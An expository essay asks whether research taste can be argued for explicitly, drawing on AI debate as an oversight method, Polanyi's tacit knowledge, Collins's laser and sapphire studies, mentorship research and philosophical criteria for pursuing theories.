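# Whether research taste can be made legible through explicit argument

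## Research taste, AI debate and the meaning of "legible"

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, directions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. A supervisor uses it to steer a student from one thesis topic to another, and a laboratory head uses it to divide a year's budget among teams. It matters most for research directions, which are lines of work that last months or years, because a bad choice of direction wastes far more time and resources than one failed experiment and takes longer to recognize.

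Research taste has become a topic in AI safety because AI systems now do a growing share of research, including safety research, and somebody has to check what they choose to work on. One proposed check is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The judge can use debate to assess a choice of research direction only to the extent that the reasons for a good choice can be put into words, but researchers often describe taste as a feeling.

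### What researchers mean by taste

Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, drew on thirty years as a mathematician at Bell Labs to ask why so few scientists make significant contributions. Part of his answer was that most of them work on unimportant problems. He judged a problem's importance mainly by whether someone had "a reasonable attack" on it, rather than by the size of the payoff. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would be worth any sum of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody had such an attack. He thought strong scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way to attack one. They also remember the small misfits between theory and evidence that other people forget.

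Anyone could apply half of this criterion. A newcomer can see why antigravity fails the test, but it is harder to judge whether a half-formed method counts as a reasonable attack on a live problem, and Hamming gave no rule for that. He also told a story that gives a reason not to judge ideas by how well their owners explain them. Bill Pfann came to his office with a dim idea, some equations and not much mathematics, and was not articulate. He went on to collect all the prizes in his field for zone melting, a way of purifying crystals. The story shows that a good direction can come with a poor explanation, but Hamming chose it knowing how it ended, so it is not evidence of how often dim ideas are good.

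Machine-learning researchers tend to describe research taste as something learned from feedback. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* begins with writing down a list of research ideas and having a respected mentor rate each one. A rating is usually worse feedback than the result of doing the project, but a learner can collect orders of magnitude more ratings. *My research process*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists intuition first among the ingredients of taste. Intuition here means a judgment someone makes without being aware of the steps that led to it. The essay describes it as a quick sense of excitement, boredom or scepticism, such as the feeling that an anomaly is important, that develops slowly through exposure and feedback. On either account, a learner could come to make these judgments without learning the reasons for them.

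Measuring research taste requires breaking it into parts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. They separate it from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running experiments. In their benchmark, the model or human under test only proposes experiments and reads reports, while a fixed AI system does all the programming, so weak programming skills don't lower a participant's score. But Jaffe and Sherburn give every participant the problem. The best model beat their human experts, which shows taste in working on a given problem but not in choosing one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of how much of the company's research its Claude models do, has a similar list that covers which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach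 is a dead end.

Judging a direction is also a different ability from thinking of one. A researcher may have many ideas but choose badly among them, and a good grant reviewer may have no ideas of their own. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents each propose five small experiments from a recent paper and rank them, and a separate system then attempted all five. The agents produced plenty of worthwhile experiments, but Kanke found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written down first. In debate, the debaters generate the ideas and the judge only compares them, so the ability at issue here is judging.

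### Two projects

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two projects. Project A extends a technique that has already worked on three problems. Project B investigates an unexpected and still unexplained result from an old experiment. A senior researcher finds B more promising but cannot say why. The head of the laboratory, who must decide, has never worked in the area.

Research taste is legible when the expert, or someone arguing on the expert's behalf, can express it as reasons that a judge without the expert's experience can understand, check and weigh. The head can do all three for project A, because the three earlier successes are easy to grasp, the results are on file, and past gains give some idea of the next one. For project B, the researcher may manage to say that the errors looked too regular to be noise. The head can understand that and check it by asking for a rerun, but weighing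 it is harder. The head would need to know how often regular errors of this kind lead anywhere, and how much that should count against a modest gain that is nearly certain. Someone who has investigated twenty anomalies may have a feel for the odds without ever having counted.

The head does have one legible reason to fund B, which is that the senior researcher has been right before. With a long enough record that is a good reason, but it is a reason to trust the researcher, and the head learns nothing about the project from it. It also doesn't help her judge a proposal from a new AI system that has no record. A persuasive argument isn't necessarily legible either, since a fluent case for project A could convince the head without containing anything she could check.

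### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as AI agents do more and more alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

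Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and they call these tasks hard to supervise. They include steering a body of research, which means assessing whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together cover enough of the problem, then dividing resources accordingly. Fuzziness alone need not cause trouble, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot specify how they know.

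Their evidence that people judge such things badly comes from the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive hypotheses. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. The example fits steering only loosely because it concerns what physicists believed. A direction can be worth pursuing even when the belief behind it is false, as Michelson and Morley's search for signs of the aether was.

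Physics recovered from its mistakes because physicists kept testing, but Bowkis and colleagues think such iteration works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. In alignment, correction may come too late, since an error could surface only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system. They also expect the division of labour to shift. Early on, humans set the research directions and agents carry out the tasks. Later, agents propose the directions, and humans evaluate outputs and allocate resources, as a funding body does. The head choosing between A and B would then be reading two proposals written by AI systems.

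### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that humans cannot judge directly. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well and rate a model's attempts. On still harder tasks, a person may miss a subtle flaw in the answer, so training on approval would reward answers that merely look right. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to find the flaw and point it out. This makes it attractive for fuzzy tasks, where no answer key exists and the reviewer's own impression is unreliable.

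The basic protocol has five steps:

1. Both systems receive a question, say "Should the laboratory fund A or B?"
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: one system's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

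Once training is over, users can stop at step 2 and simply take the answer.

In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. One answers Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can add nothing that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees one line of argument instead of the whole tree of possible arguments, and the debaters choose that line by looking for each other's weakest point.

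Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. They treat the judge $H$ as a fast procedure that returns yes or no. Alone, the judge can answer only questions of the form $H(q)$. If one system may supply a supporting argument $x$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning whether some argument checks out. If an opponent may then give a reply $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning whether some argument survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

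A weak judge can settle a debate about how many primes there are up to some large limit. One debater claims a count for the whole range and a count for its lower half, and subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If the count for the whole range is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent names that half. They keep halving until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Before that check, the judge only has to add and subtract.

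"AI safety via debate" offers this only as an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges depends on the paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats this claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

In both examples, the argument ends in a claim the judge can check alone. The traveller knows whether two weeks is soon enough, and testing one number for primality is easy. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A debate over projects A and B might end in the claim that the same errors turn up in a second dataset, which the head can check. But if it ends in the claim that anomalies of this sort tend to be worth pursuing, the head can't judge that claim without the taste that the debate was supposed to replace.

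### Who sets research agendas now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's staff still choose its research priorities and which ideas to follow up, and still decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, but this is weak evidence about their influence, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines.

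METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories in February and March 2026. Kanke reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This finding is more than six months old and concerns only reliance. A researcher who took up a model's suggestion and presented the idea as her own would be hard to detect.

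Anthropic says humans have an advantage in research taste "for now", and one of its projects suggests why it adds the qualification. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling on performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

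A second test comes closer to measuring taste. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, these results can show progress between models but not whether models choose better than people. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a research direction.

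### Three possible answers

How far the laboratory head could rely on a debate between A and B depends on why the senior researcher prefers B.

Research taste may rest on reasons that any careful judge could weigh. A researcher may be unable to say why a direction is promising only because nobody has asked the right questions, and a capable debater or a patient interviewer would draw out the reasons. If so, outsiders who read a good written case should pick successful directions about as often as the expert does. A model that predicts experts' choices from stated criteria should also do as well as one trained directly on the choices.

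Another possibility is that the reasons exist but only experts can weigh them. The remark about regular errors means a lot to someone who has seen many anomalies and very little to the head. Written arguments would then improve other experts' choices but not outsiders', and outsiders would choose worse if they followed the more fluent side. A debate could still help, but it would need a judge with years in the field, and debate was meant to work with a less capable judge.

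The remaining possibility is that the judgment depends on more than anyone could state as reasons. It would then be what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does or judges but which the person cannot put into words. One sign of this would be that experts choose well when they see the data and the experiment for themselves, while equally experienced colleagues cannot reach the same choice from the best written case. Another would be that a model trained on raw judgments stays ahead of one limited to stated criteria, however many criteria are added. No amount of such evidence would fully settle the question, because a better interviewer might still have found the missing reason.

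All of this assumes that the preference for B is worth something, which it might not be. If senior researchers choose directions no better than chance, their stated reasons could be clear but worthless, and a judge who learned to agree with them would have learned nothing useful. Agreement with experts is easier to measure than outcomes, which take years, and a laboratory that funds project A may never find out what B would have produced.

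## Tacit knowledge and the ways in which something cannot be told

Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" and developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He was a physical chemist before he became a philosopher, and his theory of how gases stick to surfaces was rejected for years.

### From the parts to the whole

Between the two books, Polanyi restated his theory for readers of a physics journal in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He began with skills. He knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance, and he could have kept cycling even if his idea of how he did it was entirely wrong.

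*Personal Knowledge* gives the rule that a cyclist follows without knowing it. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, the bicycle curves that way, and centrifugal force pushes the rider back up. If the bicycle leans at an angle $\theta$ and travels at speed $v$ along a curve of radius $r$, the forces balance when

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = g\tan\theta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2},$$

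where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a given lean, a rider going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this, and it would not help a beginner, who has no time to calculate. It is also incomplete. At very low speeds, as the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding* explains, centrifugal force is too weak to hold the bicycle up, and a quick turn of the handlebars supplies a different sideways force.

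Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of whatever they attend to, and subsidiary awareness of the particulars they rely on to do so. A batter watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and looking at the bat makes the batter miss. Recognition works the same way. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and recognised the man only in a film of him walking. The researcher who likes project B would be attending to the promise of the anomaly while relying on features of the data, such as the spacing of the errors or their resemblance to something seen years ago.

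Polanyi held that nobody can rely on a particular and attend exclusively to it at the same time. This limits one person at one moment, so it is only a partial obstacle to argument. A researcher can go back over the data after forming a judgment, and someone else can observe the researcher forming it. Polanyi allowed that motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill. He also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but when asked, they named the wrong syllables. The psychologists knew the right ones and could state what the subjects had learned but could not tell.

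He answered that such analysis is never complete. A pupil who has learned every separate movement must still find the knack of combining them, and every instruction leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge. He even said that "all understanding is tacit", including the understanding of a plain sentence. Perhaps it is, but then the point also applies to things people convey in words every day, such as railway timetables, so it can't explain why research taste should be harder to argue about than anything else. Explaining that would require knowing how wide the gap is for a particular listener.

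### The argument from the *Meno*

Polanyi had a more specific argument about research, which he built in *The Tacit Dimension* on a puzzle from Plato's dialogue *Meno*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who searches for an answer either knows what they are looking for, in which case no problem remains, or does not know, in which case they cannot expect to find it.
2. Yet scientists do make discoveries, and they make them by working on good problems.
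3. To see a good problem is to sense something hidden, namely that certain facts hang together in a way nobody yet understands.
4. Nobody can state what is hidden, or it would not be hidden.
5. So discovery depends on knowledge that the discoverer cannot yet state.

Plato's own solution was that the soul recollects what it once knew. *Tacit knowing* (2021) treats the passage as Plato's attempt to give evidence of a state between ignorance and knowledge. Polanyi placed the scientist's sense of a problem in that same state.

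The dilemma in premise 1 is false as it stands. A mathematician looking for a proof of a stated conjecture knows what would count as success and still has a problem to solve. Searching requires a way to recognise the answer, and for well-defined tasks people can write that down in full. The puzzle is stronger when applied to choosing a problem, because a researcher can use a test for success to decide when to stop looking, but not to decide whether the search is worth starting.

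Premise 2 leaves out luck, since researchers can make a discovery by following a wrong idea. In *The TEA Set*, a study of physicists building a new kind of laser, Collins (1974) quotes one of them on how his group improved its design. The group had added a row of wires to make an electric field less uniform. The wires improved the discharge, but in a way that had little to do with that rationale.

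Premise 3 relies on the word "sense", which, like "notice", already implies that something is there. Researchers who spend five years on a problem that yields nothing presumably felt much the same at first as those who succeeded. The argument works only if hunches are right more often than chance, and a list of discoveries cannot show that because it omits the hunches that failed.

Premise 4 is true of the answer but not of the grounds for expecting one. Nobody can say what lies behind the errors in the old experiment, but the researcher may still be able to say that they recur at a fixed interval and persisted after the equipment was recalibrated. Similarly, a detective can justify searching a house without knowing what is inside. Polanyi's conclusion therefore holds for the content of a discovery, but the *Meno* argument does not settle whether anyone can state the reasons for pursuing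 it.

### Four meanings of "cannot be told"

A researcher who cannot explain a preference for project B may be in any of four positions.

- **Not yet said.** The researcher could give the reason but has kept it back, or has not realised that the head needs to hear it.
- **Not sayable to this listener.** A colleague in the field would understand the explanation at once, and the head would not.
- **Only showable.** The researcher can put two plots side by side and point, but any description loses what matters.
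- **Not sayable in any form.** The researcher can choose well, and neither the researcher nor anyone else can say what the choice rests on.

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, sorted tacit knowledge differently in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, summarises its three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or does not know what the other person needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group's practices, and people acquire it by taking part in them. Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit but, "as far as we can foresee", not the collective kind.

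| Meaning of "cannot be told" | What might help the head | Nearest kind in Collins's typology |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet said | A better question | Relational |
| Not sayable to this listener | Some teaching, or a judge from the field | Relational if teaching is enough, collective if only years in the field would do |
| Only showable | The plots themselves | Somatic where a body must practise; otherwise no exact match |
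| Not sayable in any form | The researcher's track record | Collective |

Collins's categories fit the four meanings only loosely because Collins sorts by why something remains unsaid, while the four meanings concern what a listener can learn. In cycling, for example, physicists can write down the equation for balance, but a beginner still has to practise. An earlier list in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) had a separate entry for things people can convey by pointing but not with words, diagrams or photographs.

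Little of research taste can be somatic, since choosing between A and B takes no trained muscles. But spotting a pattern in a plot may resemble recognising a face, and so be something that can only be shown. Part of taste may also be collective. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, because that depends on what people accept. Similarly, whether anyone would care about an explanation of the anomaly depends on what the field currently finds interesting. Collins's argument would thus apply to the researcher's sense that B matters, but much less to the sense that B will work, since whether the anomaly comes from a real effect does not depend on anyone's standards.

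The philosopher Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the idea of collective tacit knowledge. He argues that the evidence for it shows only that people interact, not that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. If he is right, taste consists of habits that each researcher has picked up from others, and Collins's reason for thinking that part of it cannot be described no longer holds.

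In 2001, Collins described speaking in well-formed phrases as an ability that people pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models have since acquired a version of it from written text, although nobody wrote out the rules for them. An ability can therefore be passed on without personal contact and without anyone putting it into words. If taste were passed on this way, the head could end up with a model that chose directions well but whose explanations were no better than the senior researcher's.

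### Copying a laser

Collins's laser study shows that the reasons for not telling can vary greatly within a single case. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later their North American sources. Success was easy to recognise because a copy either worked or did not.

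Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a group that had a working laser. Four of the twelve links he traced involved someone moving for a longer stay. The informant also had to have built a laser. Respondents described two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but no working laser.

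The written instructions for the laser's electrodes did not convey that a rough shape would work. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that conversation between the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

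The missing knowledge, that the shape need not be exact, can be stated in one sentence. The source laboratory did not pass it on because nobody there knew it. Secrecy accounts for other gaps. Scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. Almost forty years later, Collins judged that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. He had also warned in 1974 that a new experimental technique was an unusually favourable case for his thesis, and that he could not rule out someone building the laser from publications.

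His later study of sapphire is closer to research taste, because the physicists in it had to decide how long to persist with something that wasn't working. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an unusually long time when set vibrating. The team reported quality factors, which measure this, of up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had got beyond about 50 million. Part of the difficulty was the thread that held the crystal, and here too one sentence of explanation would have helped. According to an editorial in Nature, Western researchers struggled with lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

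A group from Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left behind, after which he told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed the Russian result, and in June 1999, with him in the room, they measured a value above 100 million. Their leader told Collins that they had kept going because, when the visitor said a change would make things worse, they made the change and things got worse.

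That was a reason to trust a person, like the senior researcher's record of past successes, but it took only a week to gather and rested on predictions that anyone in the room could check. The laboratory head could likewise ask the researcher who favours B to predict, before the rerun, what the errors will look like. A few correct predictions would give her some evidence that the preference has a basis, though they would not explain it.

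### What protégés gain from their mentors

Many scientists believe that students pick up research taste from their supervisors, much as the Glasgow group picked up the sapphire technique. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for evidence of this in the careers of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Good mentors attract good students, so a simple comparison would confuse talent with training. Ma and colleagues therefore paired mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not, matching their records up to the year of the prize on 11 attributes, including discipline, citations and number of students. They counted only those students of prizewinners who had graduated before the prize.

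In the raw data, protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as other mentors' students to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. In a regression that controlled for factors such as the protégé's own citations and co-authors, these figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The advantage also came late, since for about ten years after graduation the other mentors' students had stronger records, averaging 37 citations a year against the protégés' 28. Protégés did best when they worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor.

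This pattern would make sense if mentors taught a general skill in choosing problems. Ma and colleagues mention the selection of problems as something tacit knowledge can include, but they call this only "a possible account" and did not measure it. A mentor's connections may also help explain the pattern, since Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* reports that scientific honours tend to stay within narrow networks of scientists and their trainees. Another possible explanation is that trainees gain by combining what several mentors know. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, found signs of this among 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs.

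Even if mentors do pass on taste, they may do so partly in words. Over the years, supervisors tell their students why a result is dull, why a reviewer will not believe it, and which of two follow-ups to drop. These remarks are stated reasons, though each is too specific to its case for them to be printed as a manual. Career records cannot separate the effect of such reasons from that of the mentor's examples, because every protégé had both, so separating them would take an experiment. One group of students might see a mentor's ratings of several hundred ideas, and another group the same ratings with the mentor's reasons, before both groups rated new ideas. If the second group did no better, the reasons would have added little to the examples.

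### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. His best-known argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is a regress. Suppose every intelligent action required first consulting a rule. People can consult a rule well or badly, so consulting it would require another rule, and nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with assembly instructions, which are useless to someone who does not know what a screwdriver is or how to use one.

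On this view, a researcher's maxims can never capture all of their taste. "Follow anomalies that are too regular to be noise" is good advice only to someone who can tell when errors are too regular. But the regress stops once the instructions reach something the listener can already do. The laboratory head can read a graph and compare two numbers, and debaters try to reduce a dispute to a question that such skills can settle. Ryle's argument shows that the judge needs some skill of her own, but not that she needs the expert's skill.

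Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way of riding $w$, she knows that $w$ is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of $w$ under a "practical mode of presentation". Roughly, this means she thinks of $w$ as something to do, not just as something she has watched others do. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the proposal as highly contested, and some critics find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure.

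Even if taste is knowledge of facts, a researcher may not be able to state them. A person can express some facts only by pointing, as in "this is what a promising anomaly looks like", and a listener who has seen few anomalies will not know which feature "this" refers to. On Ryle's view, taste could still be described, since physicists have described the cyclist's ability fairly well, though their description does not give a listener that ability. So neither view settles how much of an expert's judgment a listener can get from an explanation.

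The laser builders needed to acquire a skill, and students who want their supervisor's taste need to acquire one too. But the head only has to choose between A and B, and she could choose well without learning to spot a promising anomaly herself, provided someone can give her the relevant reasons in a form she can check.

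## Reasons to pursue a direction and reasons to believe a claim

The laboratory head has to decide whether to pay someone to find out if the anomaly behind project B is real, not whether it is real. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated these two kinds of decision in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means, roughly, believing it, which requires evidence that it is true. Pursuing a theory means working on it, for instance by running new experiments or refining its details. Laudan used the distinction to explain how scientists can rationally leave an established theory for a new one, which almost always has less evidence behind it at first.

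### Working on ideas that are probably wrong

In 1980, the medical consensus was that excess acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers. The acid theory had produced reasonably successful treatments, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless began working on the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers, for which they later won a Nobel Prize. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that they were right to pursue it even though the evidence at the time favoured acid. They had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and the 1954 study had not used the silver stain they relied on, so their theory was a serious possibility.

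Some reasons for pursuing a theory do little to show that it is true. Most testable theories are false, so being testable hardly makes a theory more likely to be true. Testability is still a good reason to work on a theory, because researchers will learn something whatever the result of the test. Fleisher points out that an anomaly can be evidence against the theory that fails to explain it and also a reason to pursue that theory, because it gives researchers a definite problem to work on. Edward Morley's continued search for the aether, for example, greatly improved the design of later experiments.

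The neglect of a theory can also be a reason both to pursue it and to doubt it. Almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory, so two more researchers could contribute far more to it than to the crowded acid theory. But other scientists had presumably neglected it because they judged it unlikely, and their judgment was evidence against it.

In a debate over the two projects, the debater for A might show that a fault in the equipment probably caused the regular errors. The head could accept this and still fund B, provided that the payoff from a real effect would be large enough. Suppose a project costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$, and is worth $V$ if it succeeds and $W$ if it fails. Its expected net value is

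$$pV + (1-p)W - C.$$

Say that each project costs 10 units. Project A has a 90% chance of a gain worth 15, and a failure would still be worth 1. Project B has a 15% chance of uncovering an effect worth 100, and a failure would be worth 2, because other laboratories with the same equipment would want to know about the fault. Then

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 1 - 10 = 3.6, \qquad \text{B: } 0.15 \times 100 + 0.85 \times 2 - 10 = 6.7.$$

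B is the better choice, although it will probably fail. These numbers are invented, but Fleisher assumes the same figure, 15%, for a reasonable degree of belief in the bacterial theory in 1980.

If B's chance of success is 10% instead of 15%, its expected value falls to 1.8 and A becomes the better choice. The two projects have equal expected value when B's chance is about 12%. The head can follow every step of this calculation, but the answer depends on whether somebody can tell a 15% chance from a 10% chance, and the senior researcher cannot explain the estimate for B. An argument for pursuing a project is therefore not fully legible unless the estimates in it can be explained.

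The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce studied such trade-offs in the 1870s under the name "economy of research". On this view, the most likely explanation is not always the one to test first. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a real effect explains the errors and a 10% chance that a faulty clock does. Checking the effect takes 20 days, and checking the clock takes half a day. If the researcher stops as soon as one explanation is confirmed, starting with the clock takes $0.5 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.5$ days on average, and starting with the effect takes $20 + 0.85 \times 0.5 \approx 20.4$. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup develops Peirce's idea into a family of formal models. He argues that thinking up hypotheses and choosing among them should both be judged by whether the resulting hypotheses are worth pursuing.

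### Lists of criteria

Scientists rarely put probabilities and payoffs on their ideas and more often appeal to general qualities of good work, which several writers have tried to list. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) named plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. In his view, the accuracy and scope of physics make up for the dullness of lifeless matter, while biology is less exact but studies more interesting things. He thought scientists use these standards to judge how deep a problem is, and should choose problems that are "neither too hard nor too easy" for them.

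The three criteria conflict because plausibility and scientific value encourage conformity, while originality encourages dissent. Polanyi gave an example of physicists rejecting a result as implausible. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but they did not believe the result or think the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by dismissing it. They could have told an outsider that the result conflicted with what physicists already knew, but not where Rayleigh had gone wrong. Such a judgment can also be mistaken, as Polanyi knew from the years in which chemists rejected his own theory of gases.

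In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities that a good theory should have: accuracy (it agrees with existing observations), consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), scope (it explains more than it was designed to explain), simplicity (it brings order to a confused set of facts) and fruitfulness (it leads to new findings).

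Kuhn meant the list for choosing between theories, and only fruitfulness is directly about future work. But his main example shows why scientists need separate reasons for pursuing a theory. Copernicus's account of the planets was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Nobody would have made those revisions without some reason other than accuracy to work on a sun-centred system.

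Criteria for choosing what to work on tend to deal more directly with the benefits of the work and the effort it requires than criteria for believing a claim do. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer proposes judging an experiment by how much scientists would learn from it, how likely it is to succeed, and how feasible it is. Fischer later adds more specific signs of a good experiment, such as a clear signal and a simple set-up. Funders in the effective altruism movement compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Novelty in a research direction is much like neglectedness, since few people can already be working on something new.

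### How the same criteria lead to different choices

The head could understand every word on these lists and still not know which project to fund. Kuhn gave two reasons why shared criteria do not settle a choice, one of which is that they are imprecise. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its motion, where Ptolemy needed two, but predicting a planet's position took just as much calculation in either system. Whether Copernicus's system was simpler therefore depended on what it was used for.

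The other reason is that the criteria conflict. The oxygen theory of combustion explained why substances gain or lose weight in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which of these facts mattered more. Okasha (2011) notes in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that splitting an ambiguous criterion into two can remove the ambiguity, but adds another criterion to weigh.

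The conflict between projects A and B is easy to see once someone has scored them out of 10:

| | Importance | Tractability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Project B | 9 | 4 | 8 |

One reviewer cares most about getting results and gives the three criteria weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For this reviewer,

$$\text{A} = 0.3 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 3 = 6.9, \qquad \text{B} = 0.3 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 8 = 6.3.$$

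A second reviewer prefers important and unusual work and uses weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The totals become 5.7 for A and 7.7 for B. The reviewers agree about every fact in the table and about which qualities matter. They still choose different projects, and on Kuhn's view neither is irrational.

Writing the disagreement down does make it smaller. If the weights are $w_I$, $w_T$ and $w_N$ and add up to 1, B's lead over A is

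$$3w_I - 5w_T + 5w_N = 5 - 2w_I - 10w_T.$$

Project A wins whenever tractability's weight is above 0.5, and project B wins whenever it is below 0.375. The reviewers can therefore disagree about importance and novelty, so long as they settle whether tractability should count for about half of the total. That question is narrower than which project is better, and the head could follow an argument about it.

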